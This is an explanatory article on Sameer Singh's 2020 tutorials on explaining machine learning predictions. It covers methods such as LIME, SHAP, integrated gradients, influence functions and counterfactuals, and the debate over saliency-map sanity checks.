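# Sameer Singh's 2020 tutorials on explaining machine learning predictions

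## What the two tutorials covered and when they advise explaining a model

A machine learning model learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a loan application or a film review, into a prediction. Many modern models use millions of numerical parameters to do this, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular application failed. Researchers in interpretability, or explainability, look for ways to describe what such a model does in terms people can understand. In late 2020 Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, taught two tutorials on this work, each with two colleagues. One was at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. The other was at NeurIPS, a large general conference on machine learning.

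Before these tutorials, Singh had co-written LIME (2016) with Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Carlos Guestrin. LIME explains a single prediction of any model by fitting a much simpler model around it. In 2019 he taught part of a tutorial at NAACL, another NLP conference, on adversarial examples, which are inputs with slight changes that should not matter but make a model fail. *Adversarial Examples in NLP* (Singh, 2019) gave security, evaluation and bug-finding as reasons to build them, and listed interpretability with a question mark. The EMNLP tutorial dropped the question mark and included adversarial changes as one way to explain a prediction. In a later talk, *How Language Models Work (and That's Why They Don't)*, Singh discussed the limits of large language models, which he traced to how developers build them.

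### Dates, audiences and contents

Wallace, Gardner and Singh presented *Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models* (2020) on Zoom on 19 November 2020. Eric Wallace was a PhD student at UC Berkeley and the lead developer of AllenNLP Interpret, a software toolkit for explaining language models. Matt Gardner was a senior research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI. The EMNLP organisers chose the tutorial as one of seven from 43 proposals, which several conferences had solicited jointly, according to the Association for Computational Linguistics' *The 2020 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing Tutorial Abstracts* (2020). The organisers classed it as "cutting-edge" rather than introductory. Wallace and colleagues expected their audience to know the common NLP tasks, the main network architectures in outline, how a network represents words as vectors, and how backpropagation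 computes gradients (the rates at which a network's output or error changes as its numbers change).

They planned three hours of material with a half-hour break. Wagner (2021), who published a summary of the tutorial, gives the recording's length as 4 hours 27 minutes. The tutorial began with the motivation and a survey of other ways to study a model. It then covered how to find which parts of an input, which general decision rules, and which training examples led to a prediction, in that order. It ended with a session on writing the code and a list of open problems. In 2022 a lecture at the University of Washington reused its slides on gradient methods.

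Lakkaraju, Adebayo and Singh's NeurIPS tutorial, *Explaining Machine Learning Predictions* (2020), followed on 7 December. It lasted two and a half hours, including questions, with another question session two days later. Himabindu Lakkaraju, an assistant professor at Harvard, works on explaining models to decision-makers such as judges and doctors. Julius Adebayo was a PhD student at MIT. The NeurIPS abstract lists no prerequisites and describes the tutorial as a practical introduction. Lakkaraju and colleagues went through more than 300 slides covering why people need to understand models, the methods, how the methods perform on tables, images and text, how to evaluate explanations, the limits of explanations (nearly a fifth of the slides), and future research.

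All three presenters were scheduled to repeat the tutorial at the AAAI conference on 3 February 2021 (*AAAI 2021 Tutorial*, 2021). On 5 July Singh alone gave a one-hour version at CPAIOR, a conference on constraint programming, AI and operations research. His was the last of six talks in CPAIOR's *Program for Monday, July 5th* (2021). Three of the others dealt with formal verification, which means proving that a network has some stated property. Another presented logic-based explanations with guarantees as a standard for judging the heuristic explanations in common use. The slides for Singh's talk, by Singh, Lakkaraju and Adebayo (2021), keep the joint material's definition of an explanation, the uses of explanations and the advice on when to explain a model, which suggests that Singh was prepared to teach these parts himself.

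### What counts as an explanation

Lakkaraju and colleagues define an explanation as an "interpretable description of the model behavior". It has to be faithful to the classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and understandable to the user.

These two requirements conflict. Sending the user every parameter of the model would be perfectly faithful but useless. Sending a long list of example predictions would leave the user to guess the pattern. The remaining options on the slides are to summarise the model as a short program, a set of rules or a decision tree; to pick out the features or data points that matter most; or to describe what would flip the prediction. Each of these leaves something out so that a person can read the rest. The definition also calls for a description of the model's behaviour rather than its mechanism, so a set of rules that reproduces the model's outputs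 can satisfy it even if the model arrives at them in a quite different way.

A *post hoc* explanation describes a model after it has been trained, without changing it. If a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans, a *local* explanation covers one refusal, or the model's behaviour on very similar applications. For example, the explanation might be that late card payments counted most for this applicant. A *global* explanation covers every applicant, perhaps as a set of rules for each combination of income, debt and payment history.

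The NeurIPS tutorial's reason for using a local explanation is that a global one may be too complicated. The boundary between approval and refusal may depend on dozens of variables in a way that no short set of rules can describe, yet be almost straight near one applicant. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore relax their definition for local explanations, requiring only a description of the model's behaviour "in a target neighborhood".

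The explanation given to the refused applicant cannot show whether the bank's model treats women worse than men. Lakkaraju and colleagues say that local explanations help people check whether a single prediction rests on the right reasons, while global explanations help them find biases against groups and judge whether a model is fit to deploy. They call the two complementary, since people don't have time to read enough individual explanations to spot a pattern across a population.

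### Who needs an explanation, and for what

The slides give five uses for understanding a model and illustrate each with a short scenario. They also list four groups with a stake in that understanding: end users, decision makers, regulatory agencies, and researchers and engineers. Lakkaraju and colleagues do not match the groups to the uses, but most of the matches are clear from the scenarios.

| Use | Scene | Who would act on it |
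|---|---|---|
| Debugging | An image model answers "Siberian husky" on the strength of the wrong features | Engineers, who fix the model |
| Bias detection | A model rates a defendant risky to release, using race and gender | Judges, regulators or engineers |
| Recourse | A refused loan applicant learns that a salary 50,000 higher and three months of punctual card payments would bring approval | The applicant |
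| Knowing when to trust a prediction | A model diagnoses men from colds and coughs but women from their ID numbers | A doctor, who disregards its predictions for women |
| Vetting before deployment | The same diagnostic model | A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which withholds approval |

These are illustrations, not findings, and the explanation is correct in all of them. Near the end of the same slides, the presenters say people commonly hypothesise that explanations help detect bias, and they ask for more rigorous studies of this.

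The diagnostic model is also an awkward example for a tutorial that defends local explanations for their simplicity, because the fault is exposed by a global explanation, with one rule for all men and one for all women. A local explanation for one female patient would show a doctor that the model used her ID number. To learn that the model does this for women in general, the doctor would need many more cases or a different kind of explanation.

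According to Wagner, the EMNLP presenters advised starting from a goal, because different goals lead to different definitions of interpretability. They allowed that a project can do without interpretability when accuracy on test data closely reflects the project's goal. That condition can be hard to meet. A model that reads ID numbers can score well on test data if the numbers also predict the answer there, for instance because one clinic issued a block of them to its sickest patients.

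Kim's (2024) lecture slides list three situations in which one may not want to explain a model: the prediction has no significant consequences, the problem is already well studied with plenty of evidence, or people might game the system. The last is relevant to recourse. Telling applicants exactly what would get them a loan helps those who go on to become better borrowers and equally helps those who pay three card bills on time and then stop. Whether a lender should worry about this depends on how closely the model's features track the ability to repay, which can't be determined from an explanation of the model alone.

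### Interpretable models or post hoc explanations

Someone who needs to understand a model has two options. One is to build an inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, which people can read directly. The other is to explain a black box, a model whose workings its users cannot see or make sense of, post hoc. The NeurIPS tutorial advised building an interpretable model if it can be accurate enough for the setting ("DO IT!") and using post hoc explanations otherwise. Singh and colleagues repeat this advice word for word in the CPAIOR slides, so Singh also taught it on his own account.

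The slides cite Cynthia Rudin for this advice. In her 2019 *Nature Machine Intelligence* article, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, she urges people to use interpretable models instead. Kim quotes her calling it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Kim adds that researchers have long built structure into their models to improve performance, whether or not they had interpretability in mind, so constraining a model's form need not make it perform worse. Rudin also argues that an explanation that agreed with the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. Any other explanation, she argues, is wrong somewhere, and the person relying on it cannot tell where.

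Lakkaraju and colleagues had three reasons for spending the rest of the tutorial on post hoc methods anyway:

- In some settings a more complex model may be more accurate.
- Some people have too little data to train a model of their own.
- Sometimes all that anyone has is a proprietary black box.

The first reason does not contradict Rudin, who denies only that the trade-off is necessary. How often it arises and how large it is are empirical questions that depend on the kind of data, and the tutorial's hedged wording ("may exist", "in certain settings") leaves them open. The NeurIPS abstract is less carefully worded. It states that most accurate models in deployment are not interpretable, which could be true even if companies could have deployed simpler models without losing accuracy.

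The other two reasons are different and seem stronger, because Rudin's advice is for people who can choose a model. A hospital that has bought a diagnostic system and lacks the data to train a replacement has no such choice, and neither does an outside auditor. This justifies the auditor in using post hoc explanations, but it does not justify the vendor in selling a black box. A regulator who agreed with Rudin could accept the point about auditors and still refuse to approve the product.

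The advice leaves practitioners to decide what counts as "accurate enough" and how much accuracy to give up for a readable model. The only way to find out whether an interpretable model would be accurate enough is to build one and compare, so following the advice means starting with a simple model in any project that has the data for it. The choice is still a standard part of teaching. For example, a 2025 course at Carnegie Mellon University has Rudin's article on its reading list and includes the trade-offs between the two approaches among its learning goals.

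### Two starting points

Wallace and colleagues barely raise this choice. Neural networks were already the standard tool in their field, and they want to explain predictions because these networks fail in unexpected ways. The networks reinforce racial biases and solve tasks through surface patterns. For example, a model that should judge whether one sentence follows from another may just check how many words the two share. The NeurIPS tutorial begins instead with decisions about people's bail, loans and medical treatment. Recourse is central to that tutorial but absent from the EMNLP outline, whose example uses are finding a model's weaknesses, raising or lowering users' trust in it, and studying qualities such as fairness that are hard to define formally.

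Wallace and colleagues compare explanations of single predictions with three other ways of studying a misbehaving network. Challenge test sets, and error analysis more generally, show where a model fails but not why it gave a particular answer. Probing looks for a property, such as a word's part of speech, in a network's internal vectors, but the prediction may not depend on that property. For probing, both tutorials refer people to an earlier 2020 tutorial, Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick's *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP*. A model can also generate a rationale, which is text that justifies its answer. The rationale isn't guaranteed to explain the prediction made alongside it, as Wagner notes from the recording, but a person can still check its claims before making a decision.

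The two tutorials also use some of the same words differently. The EMNLP outline lists Anchors, a method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that finds conditions sufficient to determine a prediction, under "global decision rules", while the NeurIPS tutorial lists it under local explanations. The NeurIPS label fits better because the rules hold only for inputs similar to the one the method started from.

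"Model-agnostic" is more troublesome because the two tutorials use it differently. Wallace and colleagues apply it to gradient methods, which they prefer for being model-agnostic, easy to compute and "(largely) faithful". They say this just after criticising the use of attention weights as explanations, and the word makes sense in that comparison because only some networks have attention weights, whereas practically any neural network has gradients that can be computed. But computing them requires access to the network itself. Lakkaraju and colleagues reserve "model-agnostic" for methods that need only the model's inputs and outputs. The hospital with a vendor's sealed diagnostic system can use those methods, but not the gradient methods that the EMNLP tutorial calls model-agnostic.

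## Choosing and computing an explanation

There are dozens of methods for explaining a model post hoc. Most fall under one of the three questions that Wallace and colleagues asked, about inputs, rules and training examples. The NeurIPS material on recourse adds a fourth question, about what would have to change for the model's prediction to be different.

### Which parts of the input mattered?

Most methods for this question produce a feature attribution, a score for each word, pixel or table column. The input gradient takes the least computation. Let f(x) be the model's score for the class it predicted on an input x with parts x₁, x₂, .... The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes for a tiny change in xᵢ. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all the parts in one pass, and colouring each pixel by its gradient makes a saliency map.

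Text needs an extra step because a network represents each word as a vector of numbers, so each word has many gradients that must be combined into a single score. The EMNLP slides, which Marasović reuses in *A Quick Tour of NLP Explainability*, list three ways to do this: add the gradients up, take the length of the gradient vector, or take its dot product with the word's own vector. The slides don't recommend one, though the choice can affect which word scores highest. It is also unclear what a tiny change to a word means, since there is no word a tiny distance from "bad". Lakkaraju and colleagues raise a similar doubt about tables, where a column may hold categories, and suggest perturbation methods there.

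Raw gradients are often noisy, so that a saliency map looks like speckle. SmoothGrad adds random noise ε to the input N times and averages the results:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/N) Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Gradients also saturate. Suppose a model's score is min(x, 1), where x measures how positive the wording of a review is. At x = 2 the score has reached its ceiling and the gradient is 0, as if the wording did not matter. SmoothGrad gives 0 as well unless the noise is large enough to reach the slope. Integrated gradients fixes this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to x:

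IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole rise in the score. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), but they depend on the baseline. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the model recognises penguins by their black backs.

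For a sealed model, one needs a perturbation method such as LIME, which has five steps:

1. Sample variants of the input, for instance by deleting random sets of words.
2. Get the model's prediction for each variant.
3. Weight each variant by its similarity to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted predictions.
5. Use the simple model as the explanation.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, state the fit as a weighted least-squares problem. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

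Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z is a variant, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words it keeps. D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls as variants get further from x. Ω limits the explanation to K words, because it is zero for up to K non-zero word weights and infinite for more. With 5,000 variants, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

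Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. Their image version switches patches of the picture on and off, so it can't explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the sepia covers the whole picture. And if the model's output curves sharply even close to x, no straight line will fit it. They suggest measuring the fit and showing the result to the user.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. If the words of a text are added one at a time, a word's Shapley value is the change in the model's output when that word is added, averaged over every possible order. The values sum to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for the empty one. A text of 20 words has over a million subsets, so for anything longer than a phrase the software has to estimate the average.

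### A worked example: "not bad"

Suppose a sentiment model gives the review "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive. It gives "bad" alone 0.1, "not" alone 0.3 and an empty text 0.5.

The simplest attribution method deletes one word at a time and scores each word by how much the probability falls. Deleting "not" lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.1, so "not" scores 0.7. Deleting "bad" instead lowers it to 0.3, so "bad" scores 0.5.

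Each word's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the output over the two possible orders of adding the words. Adding "not" first moves the output from 0.5 to 0.3, a change of −0.2. Adding it after "bad" moves the output from 0.1 to 0.8, a change of +0.7. The average is 0.25. The changes for "bad" are −0.4 and +0.5, which average 0.05.

LIME would fit a linear function, g = a + b × (not) + c × (bad), to the four predictions. (The formula for g in the 2016 paper has no constant a, but without one g would have to be 0 for the empty text.) If all four texts count equally, b is 0.25 and c is 0.05. These match the Shapley values, though the two methods generally differ when there are more than two words. LIME gives less weight to texts unlike the original. If the full text has weight 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, b is 0.52 and c is 0.32.

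| Method | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one word | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Linear fit, LIME-style weights | 0.52 | 0.32 |

All of these numbers are correct. They differ because they were computed with different weights on the model's output for texts unlike the review. As the weight on the empty text shrinks towards zero, the linear fit approaches the deletion scores of 0.7 and 0.5. So whoever chooses the weights can make "bad" look irrelevant or important without changing the model. Lakkaraju and colleagues list four things a user of LIME can set: how to perturb the input, how to measure distance, how local to be and how to express the result. They call the method "quite customizable" and add, "Maybe to a fault?" Anyone who relies on a LIME explanation, such as an auditor, should at least ask for the settings.

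The table also hides the interaction between the words, which no pair of scores can show. "Not" and "bad" each make the review look worse alone, but together they make it look better. An exact description therefore needs a term for the pair. It starts at 0.5, subtracts 0.2 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad", and adds 0.9 when both are present.

### Deleting words until little is left

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. The words left after this "input reduction" can be uninformative, though one would expect them to be the ones that matter. In one example, a model answering the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph of text gave the same correct answer when the question was reduced to "did", and its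 confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

This was typical of that dataset (SQuAD), where the reduced questions averaged 2.3 words. Crowd workers who saw the reduced questions scored 32 out of 100, against 81 for those who saw the originals. Feng and colleagues blame the models, which had not been trained to have low confidence on nonsense. When they trained the model further to be less confident on reduced inputs, the average reduced question grew to five words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. It would be a mistake, then, to read "did" as the reason for the Tesla answer. Input reduction is more useful for exposing a flaw in a model than for explaining a single prediction.

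Scores for parts of the input also cannot identify a reason that is missing from the input. Marasović's example is a question about where a frisbee in play is likely to be. The answer is "air", and the reason is a fact about frisbees that the question doesn't mention.

### Which rule is enough to fix the prediction?

To find a sufficient rule, Anchors generates variants z of the input x and measures the precision of each candidate rule A:

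precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A)

The search extends the candidates, for example from single words to longer phrases, until one reaches a precision threshold. The NeurIPS slides use the sentence "This movie is not bad", with variants that replace "movie" with "audio", "novel" or "footage". If the model rates nearly all of these as positive, then "not" and "bad" together are an anchor. Neither word is enough alone in this example, because the model tends to rate each as negative.

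An anchor can therefore express a combination that word scores miss, and it includes a condition for when it applies. But its precision holds only for the kind of variants the software generated. For example, "Not funny, just bad" also contains both words, but a method that only swaps nouns would never test it. An input close to the model's decision boundary may also need so many conditions that the rule is nearly as long as the input.

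A universal trigger is a word or phrase that pushes a model towards one answer whatever the rest of the input is. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found triggers for models trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may or may not follow from the first. On pairs where it does follow, one trigger cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. Wallace and colleagues took this as confirmation that the models exploit biases in the dataset. If nearly every training sentence with a certain word belongs to a pair labelled "contradiction", the word is a good clue only within that dataset. Wagner notes the same point from the EMNLP recording, that triggers may simply be good features given the data. The triggers also worked on models other than the one used to find them, which is easier to explain by a shared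 fault in the data than by a quirk of one network.

### Which training examples caused it?

The direct way to find out whether a training example mattered is to remove it, train the model again and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for every example would take as many training runs as there are examples. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted influence functions, a tool from statistics, to estimate the result without retraining. When one removes example z from a training set of n examples, the model's loss (its error) on a test input changes by roughly

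(1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H gives a shift in the parameters, and multiplying that shift by ∇L(test) gives the change in the loss on the test input. A large positive result means that the model would do worse on this input without z.

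Lakkaraju and colleagues write that the results can be used to find mislabelled examples, which tend to have a large influence on their own loss, and to detect a mismatch between the training data and the data a model receives in use. They also list a harmful use, crafting examples that poison a model.

This takes a lot of computation, since H has 10¹⁶ entries for a network with 100 million parameters. Programs avoid building H by approximating its effect on one vector at a time, but they still need a gradient for every candidate example. The approximation is also doubtful, because the derivation assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, and a deep network's loss is not that simple. Both tutorials cite work by Basu and colleagues (2020) on how inaccurate the estimates can be for deep networks. Even an exact answer might mislead, since removing one of ten near-identical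 reviews may change almost nothing even though the ten together determine the prediction.

The EMNLP slides add that an influential example can be hard to interpret, because a person has to guess what the model learned from it. An alternative called representer points splits the output into one term per training example. Each term is a learned weight multiplied by the example's similarity to the input. The method can also reveal similar training examples that count against the prediction.

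### What change would reverse it?

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would get a different answer. The basic version looks for the smallest such change. For an applicant x and a desired outcome y′, the method of Wachter and colleagues searches for the x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired outcome, the second penalises moving far from the applicant's real situation, and λ balances the two. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues scale the changes in all the features, so that income and age are comparable, and add them up. Their search uses the model's gradients, so the applicant's own advisers could not run it if the bank kept the model's internals private.

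The nearest x′ may be useless to the applicant, for example if it requires a different race or a lower age. Ustun and colleagues therefore search only among changes a person can make, and choose the easiest one. They measure difficulty in percentiles, so moving from the 90th percentile of income to the 95th counts as harder than moving from the 50th to the 55th. Their method works on linear models. For other models, the NeurIPS slides suggest fitting a linear approximation with LIME first, so any error in LIME's fit becomes an error in the advice.

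Features also affect one another. In the slides' example, an applicant learns that cutting a debt from 3,250 dollars to 1,000 would bring approval. Reducing the debt takes a year, by which time the applicant is a year older, and the model rejects the application again. Causal versions add a model of which features influence which, and penalise an x′ whose features are inconsistent with one another. In principle they need the full causal graph, which a lender will seldom have, but according to the slides, partial knowledge seems to work in practice.

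For text, the EMNLP tutorial covered adversarial changes, small edits that flip a prediction. Wagner calls these "rarely actionable", since the edits are often nonsense, such as replacing "tony" with "cookie-cutter" in a film review. But some are informative. In one test where a model had to fill in a pronoun, the informative edit changed "doctor" to "woman". Later work tried to make the edits more natural. A method that Marasović developed with Ross and Peters masks the words with the largest gradients and has a language model fill the gaps. It keeps the versions that favour the chosen answer and searches for the smallest share of words it can mask and still succeed.

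### Describing the whole model

All of the methods above except triggers explain one prediction at a time. One way to get a global explanation is to select a few local ones. SP-LIME runs LIME on many inputs and picks a small set whose explanations together cover as many of the important features as possible. Picking greedily, one explanation at a time, guarantees at least 63% of the best achievable coverage. The other main approach, distillation, trains a readable model, such as a small decision tree or a set of rules, to copy the black box's predictions. A larger tree copies them more accurately but is harder to read, so the user has to decide how many disagreements with the black box to tolerate.

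### Generated text and large language models

Two of the open problems that Wallace and colleagues listed have since become more pressing: how to explain output that is not a class label, such as a translation, and how to adapt the methods to large pretrained models. Gradients, LIME and SHAP all need a single number to explain, so they cannot be applied directly to a paragraph of generated text.

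*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses what had become a standard workaround. It takes the text the model wrote for the full prompt, masks parts of the prompt, and measures how probable that same text remains. The probability is a number, so attribution can proceed as before. But it depends on the exact wording, so a sentence may get a high score even if masking it leads the model to give the same answer in other words.

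SPEX also deals with the problem in the "not bad" example. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" a positive score each, whereas SPEX finds that the pair matters. Earlier methods for finding such combinations checked every one, so they could handle only about 20 input parts, while SPEX can handle about 1,000. It relies on the observation that only a few combinations, mostly small ones, drive the output. Its masking patterns come from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver locate a few wrong bits in a long message without checking every possibility. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's output on newly masked prompts up to 20% better than single-part scores did.

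Kang and colleagues tried SPEX on a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, got this wrong 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two uses of the word "trolley". SPEX found a combination of four words: both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested both explanations. Replacing "trolley" with words like "tram" made little difference, while replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This test is better evidence than a plausible heat map because it checks a prediction of the explanation, but it covers only one prompt and one model.

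The method needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a prompt with 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this to about a tenth. They noticed that when a large combination matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. Decision trees are good at learning this pattern, so Butler and colleagues train a set of trees to imitate the language model on masked prompts, then read the combinations off the trees. If the trees imitate the model badly, the explanation may describe the trees instead. Combinations are also harder to read than single scores. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) makes a related criticism of SPEX, that researchers compared its combinations with human annotations that were only flat lists of words. It also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

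Training data is the harder case. ProxySPEX can also find groups of training examples that matter jointly, including near-duplicates that influence functions can miss. But Butler, Agarwal and colleagues demonstrated this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Each measurement requires training a new model on a different subset of the data, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model. Pretraining adds another difficulty, already mentioned in the EMNLP slides, because the examples that seem influential when a developer adapts a pretrained model may depend on which model the developer started from.

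## Checking whether an explanation reflects the model

A developer can compare a model's predictions with the correct labels, but nobody has a list of correct explanations. Wallace and colleagues called this lack of ground truth an open problem. If a saliency map for a photograph of a husky highlights the snow, either the model relies on the snow or the method has produced a bad map, and nobody can tell which from the map alone.

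An explanation can be partly checked. Wagner notes that the EMNLP presenters advised comparing an approximate method with its slower, exact version. For instance, one could check an influence-function estimate for a training example by retraining the model without that example. This tests the approximation, but even an exact method may measure the wrong thing. The NeurIPS tutorial covered faults that count against an explanation even when nobody knows the right one. The explanation may not depend on the model, it may change sharply when the input barely changes, or someone may have rigged it.

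### Randomizing the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the idea that an explanation of a model must depend on what the model has learned. A network stores what it has learned in its parameters, so replacing those with random numbers should change the explanation. For example, the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has gradient (w₁, w₂), so an explanation based on the gradient changes when the weights do.

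Adebayo and his co-authors tried this on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They randomized the block of layers nearest the output, then the next block as well, and so on back to the input, in 17 steps. At each step they recomputed the saliency map for the same picture and measured how similar it was to the original map.

The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, and they still showed the bird's outline even when the network could no longer recognise anything. This method computes gradients in the usual way but discards negative values at each layer on the way back, which produces crisp outlines. Guided GradCAM, which builds on the same method, failed too. The maps did change for plain gradients and for GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark broad regions of the picture.

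With integrated gradients, the bird stayed visible. The method's formula multiplies by the input image, so the image shows up regardless of what the network has learned. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, almost immediately lost all relation to the original.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, much as an edge detector would, which is a simple filter that involves no model. Someone who sees the outline of a bird next to the word "junco" may well think the outline shows why the model chose that label.

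### Why some methods cannot respond

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explained part of this failure in *When Explanations Lie*. Several methods start with a relevance score at the output and pass it back towards the input, multiplying by one matrix per layer. In some of these methods, the matrices contain no negative numbers. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

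In a simple example, each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The starting scores are (1, 0) for "explain cat" and (0, 1) for "explain dog". After one layer they become (2, 1) and (1, 2), which still differ clearly. After five layers they are (122, 121) and (121, 122), and the two heat maps look the same once the software has scaled them for display.

Sixt and colleagues tested a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the methods the theorem covers, on a photograph of a cat and a dog. It gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative scores affect each other, was the only method in this family to pass their tests.

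The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because discarding negative values during the backward pass makes the calculation non-linear. The NeurIPS slides cite a separate analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation roughly reconstructs the input. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives a single account of both kinds of method.

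Sixt and his co-authors also confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the randomization reached the early layers. In their own runs, the maps still did not change when they randomized only the last layer. That layer determines the final choice between classes, so a map that does not depend on it cannot explain why the network predicted "husky" over "wolf".

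### What passing and failing mean

A method that ignored the image and generated random speckle from the model's parameters would pass the randomization test. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that an explanation reflects the model, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also notes. Critics have argued that failing the test can also be misleading.

*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) responded to an early version of the work and defended integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and Taly had helped to invent. About 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives all of these pixels a score of zero for any network, so two maps agree on most pixels. The early version also compared scores without their signs. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between the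 original and randomized maps fell to zero.

That early version was Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues' *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Adebayo and colleagues replied that the longer paper, *Sanity Checks*, addresses these concerns. *Sanity Checks* reports the comparison with signs and finds the same drop to zero. It keeps the warning about looking at the maps, where the bird is still visible. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people see the picture rather than the numbers and that how software displays attributions needs more work.

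Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of task. When a picture contains only a digit, an explanation should highlight the digit, and it may do so even for a random network. They therefore put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network but both halves for a random one, so it passed the check, as plain gradients did.

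This weakens the case for banning guided backpropagation, but it does not answer the criticism from Sixt and his co-authors. Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks that differed in every layer, so a method could pass their test by responding only to the early layers.

Binder, Weber and colleagues make the most damaging criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They found that noisy maps, such as those from plain gradients, score well because noise never resembles other noise. They also showed that randomizing the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the lake in a picture, the network's output cannot depend on the lake, even after the upper layers are randomized. A faithful map should therefore still give the lake no weight, so a method can score better only by being less faithful.

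They also blurred the 30 patches of a picture that each method scored highest and measured how far the model's confidence fell. Here guided backpropagation and several kinds of LRP clearly beat plain and integrated gradients. The two tests probably gave different results because a method can do well on the blurring test by finding the object, which usually sits in the middle of an ImageNet photograph, while the randomization test shows whether the map depends on how the network tells objects apart. An engineer who wants to know why a model mistook a husky for a wolf needs a map that does depend on this.

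Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should respond to the parameters, but they recommend using the test only to pass or fail methods, not to rank them. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the scoring. One version averages each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the input, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. Another measures how much more complex the explanation becomes once the whole network is random. No method scored best on every task.

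Researchers still use the test, with these cautions. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as one diagnostic among several and reports that SplitLRP, one of the methods it tested, gave almost the same maps after randomization. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one of the original similarity measures because of Binder's criticism.

### Are gradient methods "largely faithful"?

The two tutorials differ little on the evidence, although the NeurIPS slides on randomization seem to contradict the EMNLP abstract, which calls gradient methods "(largely) faithful". The gradient methods in the EMNLP outline are plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and all of them respond to the model's parameters, at least when one keeps the signs. The same abstract lists unfaithful explanations as an open problem. According to Wagner, the presenters said in the recording that most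 methods do not accurately reflect the reasons for a prediction, and mentioned maps that merely highlight edges.

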